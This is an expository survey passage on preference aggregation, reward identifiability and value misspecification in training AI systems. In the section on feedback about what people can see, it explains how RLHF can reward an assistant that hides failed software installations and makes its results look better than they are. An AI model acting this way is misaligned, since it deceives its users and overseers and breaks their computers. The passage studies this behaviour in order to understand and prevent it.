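Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, also question whether errors reliably indicate strength of preference. They add that even a reliable relationship would help only if developers knew its form. In one version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its utility. Someone who values two answers at 1 and 2 then chooses the same way as someone who values them at 100 and 200, so developers can't tell from the errors how much more the second person cares.

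### Why the average needs information about people

Suppose the developer knows that everyone follows the usual Bradley–Terry formula with the same amount of uncertainty. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that enough comparisons from one person would then recover that person's rewards, up to an additive constant. But anonymous votes from people with different preferences still don't show which answer has the higher average reward.

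The 70% vote for A could come from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.85 units, or from one in which 75% prefer A by 2.64 units and 25% prefer B by 10 units. The average preference favors A by 0.85 units in the first population but B by 0.52 units in the second.

Adding more pairs does not solve the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves this for any choice formula in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. One of its proofs takes any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by, say, 100, and adds 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the votes are random, so every pair splits almost evenly. With larger multipliers, populations with opposite averages produce votes as similar as we like. Therefore, no fixed amount of anonymous data can guarantee the right ranking.

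The paper also gives a reason to use the average. The arbitrary constant in a reward function can differ from person to person. Suppose Ann's rewards for A and B are 3 and 0, and Ben's are 1 and 2. A rule that maximises the lowest reward chooses A, because the lowest rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. If we add 5 to both of Ann's rewards, she makes the same choices, but the rule now chooses B. The average is higher for A in both cases. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem.

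This is a good argument against the other rules if the developer has only comparisons. It wouldn't rule them out if the developer could also measure how well off each person was. The argument also doesn't require equal weights, and the paper acknowledges that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The paper calls the choice of aggregation a social and policy question.

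To learn the average, the developer needs to know something about who gave each label. If pairs of labels come from the same person, the developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct the result. If people of every type label each comparison, the developer can calculate the average exactly. Suppose two types are equally common, one preferring A by one unit and the other preferring B by two. Both choose A 8.7% of the time and both choose B 23.7% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is e⁻¹, and its logarithm, −1, is the sum of the two reward gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives an average gap of −0.5, so B has the higher average reward.

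This works because the Bradley–Terry odds multiply when both people agree. But the method discards the other 68% of comparisons, and that share grows with the number of types. The paper proves that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

It tested the method with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. The figures for DPO were 67.4% and 71.7%. The gains are modest given how many extra labels the method needs.

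Learning a separate reward function for each type or person would waste less data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one way to do this when the developer has recorded who gave each label. The method represents each annotator's rewards as a blend of a few shared reward functions, so a new annotator has to make only a few comparisons. The developer can then choose an aggregation rule explicitly and later change it without collecting the labels again.

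### Good and bad compromises

If a method sees only rankings, it can't distinguish a compromise that everyone likes from one that everyone barely tolerates. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three types of question and three strategies for answering them. The system can't tell the types of question apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The questions play the role of voters, and these utilities fit the example:

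| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

The Borda count chooses A, but C has the highest total because it is nearly as good as the best strategy on every question. If C were worth only 0.1 on each question, the rankings would stay the same, but C would be the worst choice.

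Zhao and colleagues suggest that checking one's work is a strategy like C. Models that solve hard problems often go back over earlier steps, which is usually unnecessary but valuable when there is a mistake to find. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator on 50 maths and reasoning questions and choose between two correct answers, only one of which included checking. It usually chose the more direct answer. This is only suggestive evidence about what people would reward, because a model stood in for the annotators and the experiment covers only cases in which checking could not have changed the outcome.

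A Borda count can also favour a compromise too much. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but win, with 50.3% of the votes against each of the other lengths.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for every method based on error-free comparisons, there are cases where the best of *m* strategies is better than the method's choice by a factor that grows at least as fast as √*m*. They also cite a result that a small number of direct utility measurements, growing with the square of log *m*, can keep this factor below a constant. A developer could get such measurements by asking annotators to say how much better an answer is or to flag terrible ones. But people's ratings also contain errors, as with the person who rated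 the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100.

### When no scores fit the votes

Group preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no reward function can fit it. The three reward gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, but the log-odds of the votes, which the gaps would have to match, add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1.

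*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that whether a reward model encounters such a cycle depends on how much detail it keeps about each answer. A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then scores the list, so two answers with the same representation get the same score. In the cycle above, a coarse representation might be identical for A and C. The model would then predict an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer C. A finer representation separates A from C but exposes the cycle, which no set of scores can fit.

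Dong and colleagues divide the model's error exactly into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost comes from fitting a single score to votes that no single score can explain. They prove a lower bound on each part, and the two bounds move in opposite directions as the representation becomes more detailed. In experiments with simulated preferences and ratings of jokes and types of sushi, embedding loss fell with more detail while agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

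If a finer representation keeps all the information in the coarser one, the best possible fit can't get worse, because a reward model can fit the data equally well without using the extra detail. The rise in total error at high levels of detail is therefore not a reason to hide details from reward models, and it probably comes from how the rewards were fitted or restricted. A simple reward model may seem to have found a coherent group preference only because its representation is too coarse to show where people disagree.

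### Broad support or majority support

A developer who has only pairwise votes can use rules based on majorities as well as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is the only points-based voting rule that pairwise shares can determine. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses the answer that beats every other answer by a majority whenever such an answer exists.

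*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates a case in which the two approaches disagree. Two people rank three answers R, G, B from best to worst, and three people rank them B, R, G. B beats each of the others by three votes to two. But R wins an average of 70% of the votes across its two pairings and B wins 60%, so the Borda count chooses R. In the simulation, RLHF also settled on R almost every time.

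There is a good case for R, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five people rank B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability. The Borda count also takes account of the size of each majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks answers by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every answer. Young showed that if votes are reports about one right answer and voters are only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner is the most likely to be right.

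The Borda count is also population-consistent, which matters when developers merge datasets. If it puts R first for annotators in France and for annotators in Brazil, it will put R first for the two groups together. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) cites a 1978 proof by Young and Arthur Levenglick that no rule returning a set of winners without probabilities can be both population-consistent and Condorcet-consistent.

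The case for B is equally good. Three of the five people prefer B to R, and without G, which nobody ranks first, B would win under both rules. Developers usually generate the answers that annotators compare, so an answer may win the Borda count because of the weak answers that a model happened to produce. A majority winner still wins when someone adds answers that it beats, and the result doesn't depend on how often each pair appears.

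Majorities are also less sensitive to some kinds of contamination. As we saw earlier, flips never reverse a majority if they affect both labels equally and occur at a rate below one half. But they can change the Borda winner if the rate varies between pairs. For example, if the channel flipped 30% of the labels comparing R with G and no others, R's recorded average would fall from 70% to 55%, and B would win.

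The Borda count is not always better than majority voting at finding the answer with the highest average reward. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, *b* is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and *c* is worth 2 to everyone. Majorities rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, which is also the order of their average rewards. The Borda count puts *b* first because 90% of people prefer *b* to *c*.

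Majority rules have drawbacks too. They can give a bare majority everything it wants, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule can also meet its standard for giving groups influence in proportion to their size. They also need a way to handle cycles, such as a maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer would, on average, win a majority against the one picked. In the three-person cycle, each answer would have a one-third chance. Allowing chance also removes the conflict that Young and Levenglick found. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* shows that, under some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that is population-consistent, satisfies a weak form of Condorcet-consistency and is unaffected by near-copies of an answer. Language models already choose their words partly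 at random, so a lottery would be easy to use, but two people who asked the same contested question could get opposite answers.

The choice of rule can also affect the feedback. In the five-person example, the three people who like B best could falsely report that they prefer G to R. R's average share would then fall from 70% to 40%, and the Borda count would choose B. The aggregation rule would have encouraged this contamination. Majority rules don't generally remove the incentive to misreport. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, every rule that doesn't use chance sometimes rewards a false report, unless one person always decides.

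## When the remaining ambiguity changes the right decision

Different aggregation rules often choose the same answer, in which case the developer doesn't have to decide which rule is right. Other kinds of ambiguity can also leave the decision unchanged. If the true share behind the 70% vote for A is between 70 and 100%, a developer who follows the majority can choose A without learning anything more. If it is between 47 and 76%, as it was when we compared two piles of contaminated labels, the right choice depends on whether the true share is above 50%.

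Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general test. They treat a source of feedback as a function *f* that takes the true reward function and returns what a learner would see with unlimited data. Reward functions that produce the same data form a class, and the learner could end up with any member of it. A task, such as finding the best behaviour, is another function *g* of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for that task if, for all reward functions,

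*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

This is Basse and Bojinov's definition of identifiability again, but with the decision as the target instead of the reward.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Demonstrations leave the largest classes of possible reward functions. Suppose someone can give one of three answers and always gives the first. If we assume the person chooses perfectly, the rewards for the three answers could be (1, 0, 0.6) or (1, 0.9, 0). The first answer is best in both cases, so a system with the same three answers available can copy the person safely. If the first answer becomes unavailable, the third is best under the first reward function, but the second is best under the other. In tasks with several steps, perfect demonstrations also reveal little about situations the demonstrator never enters.

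Error-free comparisons reveal how someone ranks outcomes, but not how much more they value one outcome than another. Someone who ranks three outcomes from worst to best could value them at 0, 1 and 10, or at 0, 9 and 10. Suppose a system can either secure the middle outcome or take a gamble that produces the best outcome half the time and the worst otherwise. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so it is the right choice for the first set of values and the wrong one for the second. Skalse and colleagues find that most common sources of feedback are enough to compute the best behaviour in the environment where the developer collected them, but error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance.

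Noisy comparisons would reveal the middle outcome's value in this example if people's errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula with a known scale. People would choose the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time if it were worth 1, and almost always if it were worth 9. The remaining ambiguity depends on what people compare. Suppose they compare only complete two-step tasks, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much as a reward now (a discount factor of 0.9). Their comparisons can't distinguish rewards of 1 then 0 from rewards of 0.1 then 1, because both total 1 (0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1).

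Skalse and colleagues prove that if people can also compare fragments of a task, the votes identify the reward of every possible step. The votes also identify the additive constant, which comparisons between answers leave open, because one of the fragments can be empty and so have a reward of zero. This result depends on people's errors following the assumed formula exactly.

### Carrying a reward to a new environment

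An ambiguity that does no harm where the feedback was collected can matter elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other three directions work the same way, and the grid has no edges. Here are two reward functions that fit their description:

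| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both functions, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. An agent would behave identically under either function, so demonstrations there could never distinguish them. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, right is the best direction under the first function and left is the best under the second.

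Even a tiny change in the environment can make the remaining ambiguity matter. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The rewards might be 1 for success and 0 for failure, but −74.5 for success and 75.5 for failure would give the same average. If the success rate rises to 51%, the action earns an average of 0.51 under the first pair and −1 under the second. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that after any such change, however slight, reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can rank all behaviours in opposite orders.

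These theorems require rewards that are unbounded and that depend on how an action turns out, not just on the action. If we knew that every reward lay between 0 and 1, the action's average reward could change by at most 0.01. Direct comparisons between success and failure would also rule out the strange pair, so preference votes have an advantage over demonstrations for this purpose.

Changing the discount factor can still affect comparisons of complete tasks. In the two-step example, both reward functions make the task worth 1, so it beats a shortcut worth 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.8, the task is still worth 1 under the first function but only 0.9 under the second, where the shortcut becomes the better choice.

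A developer can reduce these classes by combining sources. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone whenever each rules out something the other does not. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources leave similar gaps within a single environment. A few demonstrations on the dry grid would show which way the agent wants to go.

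### When the assumed feedback channel is wrong

If the learner's model of how people choose is wrong, the classes above may not contain the true reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can almost completely reverse the learned ranking.

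In the simplest case, people barely care which option they get. A reward gap of 0.01 in favour of A produces a 50.25% vote for A, and a gap of 0.01 in favour of B produces 49.75%. If the model omits a habit that shifts votes by half a percentage point, the inferred preference would therefore reverse, though the same shift would not reverse a 70% vote. The theorem still holds if we fix the overall size of the reward function, because nearly all of that size can come from rewards that cancel out between steps and have no effect on behaviour. In these examples the reversed options have almost equal value, so the mistake loses little value in absolute terms.

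Mistakes about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more worrying. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake about either can leave the learned reward no closer to the truth than an unrelated reward, for the same reasons that rewards fail to transfer. A wrong overall noise level is harmless as long as people are equally uncertain in every situation.

These are all worst-case results, in which one contrived reward function is enough to make a model fail. The longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also contains a more encouraging theorem. If the developer needs only the best behaviour in the same environment, the logistic model will find it as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. For a choice between A and B, this is the familiar assumption that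 people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and others, which found that wrong models of behaviour could cause large errors in practice, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Feedback on what people can see

People's choices also depend on what they believe the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The user reads the log. A log without an error could mean that the assistant left the computer alone, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the message.

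Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 to the user, a failed one −5 and an untouched computer 0, and that half of installations succeed. Trying is worth −0.5 on average, so the assistant should leave the computer alone. Suppose also that the user recognises a success but thinks a log without messages has only a 10% chance of hiding a failure. A hidden failure then looks worth −0.5 to the user, and so does doing nothing, which also leaves a log without messages. Trying and hiding any failure looks worth (4 − 0.5)/2, or 1.75. Training on this user's feedback would therefore favour an assistant that tries and hides its failures, even though it breaks half the computers.

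More comparisons would not help. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, standard RLHF rewards behaviour for how good it looks to the evaluator, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that if the resulting behaviour is not the best available, the system does at least one of two things. It makes its results look better than they are, as the installer does, or it performs worse in order to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with unnecessary detail.

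A developer who knows what evaluators believe can sometimes correct for feedback based on mistaken beliefs. In an early experiment, evaluators rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it was holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating such feedback as being about the behaviour the evaluator believed had happened. The robot would then learn that people want it to grasp the ball.

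Whether this identifies the reward depends on which examples people see. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates pieces of code but never notices that one contains a security vulnerability, so the ratings are consistent with both hating vulnerabilities and liking them. Adding working code whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity. If the evaluator gives that code −3, and gives 2 to working code that seems safe, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The developer can then apply that value to the code whose vulnerability the evaluator missed.

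The same method could help with annotators who chose A because they believed a false claim in it. The developer would treat their votes as support for a version of A in which the claim is true, and learn how much they mind falsehoods from other comparisons where they noticed one. This requires knowing which annotators believed the claim, which the votes don't show but a follow-up question might.

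### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Sometimes the developer has to act before resolving the ambiguity. Suppose the feedback leaves two possible reward functions for three actions, (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6):

| Action | Value under the first reward | Value under the second | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

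The minimax regret rule picks the third action because its largest possible regret is the smallest. Tossing a coin between the first two would have an expected regret of 0.5. A developer who settled on one reward function and then optimised it would never choose the third action, because it is not the best under either function. This illustrates Manski's argument that planners can make coherent choices without first accepting one of the theories that fit the data.

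Another rule is to give each reward function a probability and maximise the average. The third action is best if the probability of the first reward function is between 40 and 60%. At 70%, the first action is better, with an average of 0.7, although it has a 30% chance of being worth nothing. The feedback can't change these probabilities, so they remain whatever the developer assumed at the start. That is a reason for caution, but a developer with good grounds for thinking one reward function more plausible would be wrong to ignore those grounds.

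Both rules depend on how the reward functions are scaled. If we multiply the second reward function by ten, the largest regrets become 10, 1 and 4, and the second action becomes the cautious choice. The developer therefore needs some way to compare the stakes under each reward function.

For the 70% vote, suppose that up to 30% of votes may be contaminated in any way, so the true share who prefer A is between 40% and 100%. If everyone cares equally, we can measure the value of choosing A over B by the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B, which lies between −0.2 and 1. The maximum regret is therefore 0.2 for choosing A and 1 for choosing B. Under minimax regret, the best choice is a lottery that picks A with probability 5/6, which limits the expected regret to about 0.17. Most developers would probably choose A outright, which raises the maximum regret only slightly, to 0.2.

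Asking for more feedback is often better than following either rule, if that feedback can distinguish the possible reward functions. In the three-action example, knowing the true reward function would raise the guaranteed value from 0.6 to 1, so this knowledge is worth up to 0.4 in reward for each decision that depends on it. An imperfect check is worth less. If the two functions are equally likely and a check identifies the right one 60% of the time, following it yields 0.6 on average, no better than taking the third action without checking.

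A developer who expects to face new choices has another reason to ask for more feedback. Regret may be small only because of the options that happen to be available, even if the developer knows little about the reward. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, whereas a close estimate of the underlying values does. If the third action in our example became unavailable, the developer would again have to choose by coin toss.

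### Where caution stops helping

Minimax regret works well in that example because there is a good compromise. It fails when the identified set contains a reward function and its negative, as it does if we assume nothing about how people's preferences produce their behaviour. Suppose helping someone is worth 10, doing nothing 0 and harming them −10, or that these values are reversed. Helping and harming each risk a regret of 20. Doing nothing has a regret of 10 in both cases, and no rule can guarantee less, so a cautious system would not help people get what they are plainly trying to get.

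With only two options, there may be no neutral choice. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a general result that minimax regret chooses between two policies by a fair coin toss when the data cannot distinguish a possibility from its mirror image. The system would then ignore the feedback.

Averaging gives a more sensible answer if we assign the reversed reward a low probability. At 1%, helping is worth 9.8 on average. But that 1% is a normative assumption. It seems much safer to assume that people mostly pursue what they want than to treat the opposite as equally likely. We can then use caution to handle the remaining uncertainty, such as whether someone prefers comfort or candour.

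### How much can a small error cost?

Even if the developer has ruled out reversed preferences and learned the target almost exactly, a powerful system might find the few cases where the learned reward is wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, a system optimises a learned value function that has passed a test of closeness to human values. They call the function catastrophic if optimising it with ever greater power drives the true value to its lowest possible level, whatever method the system uses.

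Their first example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. The learned function matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash. It is correct for three quarters of the settings, but a system that maximised it would crash the trains. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a single error among them could have the same effect.

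Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where no outcome has a perfect score, any test that permits even one error will let some catastrophic function pass. If some outcomes are perfect, a catastrophic function can pass only if the test permits errors on all of them and at least one other outcome. In a continuous world, some catastrophic function can pass however small a disagreement the test permits and however rarely it permits a larger one. The function matches human values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst outcome.

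These tests limit how common large errors are, but not where they occur. A limit on the size of every error would be much more useful. If the learned value of each outcome were within 0.05 of its true value, the outcome with the highest learned value would have a true value at most 0.1 below that of the best outcome. But the developer would need to establish this limit for every outcome the system could bring about, including those no annotator has judged.

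A third model allows a more familiar error, in which the system cares about everything that people care about but makes different tradeoffs. A restaurant's system might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. When the possible outcomes are bounded, Cross and colleagues prove that some such system will end up at the worst efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if nothing could improve without something else getting worse. That could be nearly as good as the best outcome or very bad, depending on which outcomes are possible. Preference votes could produce this error if people judge some qualities more erratically than others.

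The theorems show that catastrophic functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Training is unlikely to produce the spike in their proof by accident. To estimate the danger, we would need to know which functions training tends to produce. Their model doesn't specify this, and it also assumes unlimited optimisation.

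A developer can do something about that last assumption. Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. These systems pick at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the very best. In the railway with 20 switches, suppose one crash is the only outcome the learned function gets wrong. A system that maximised the function would choose the crash every time. One that picked at random from the top 1% of settings would choose it about once in 10,500 attempts, but it would usually choose a slightly worse setting than the best.
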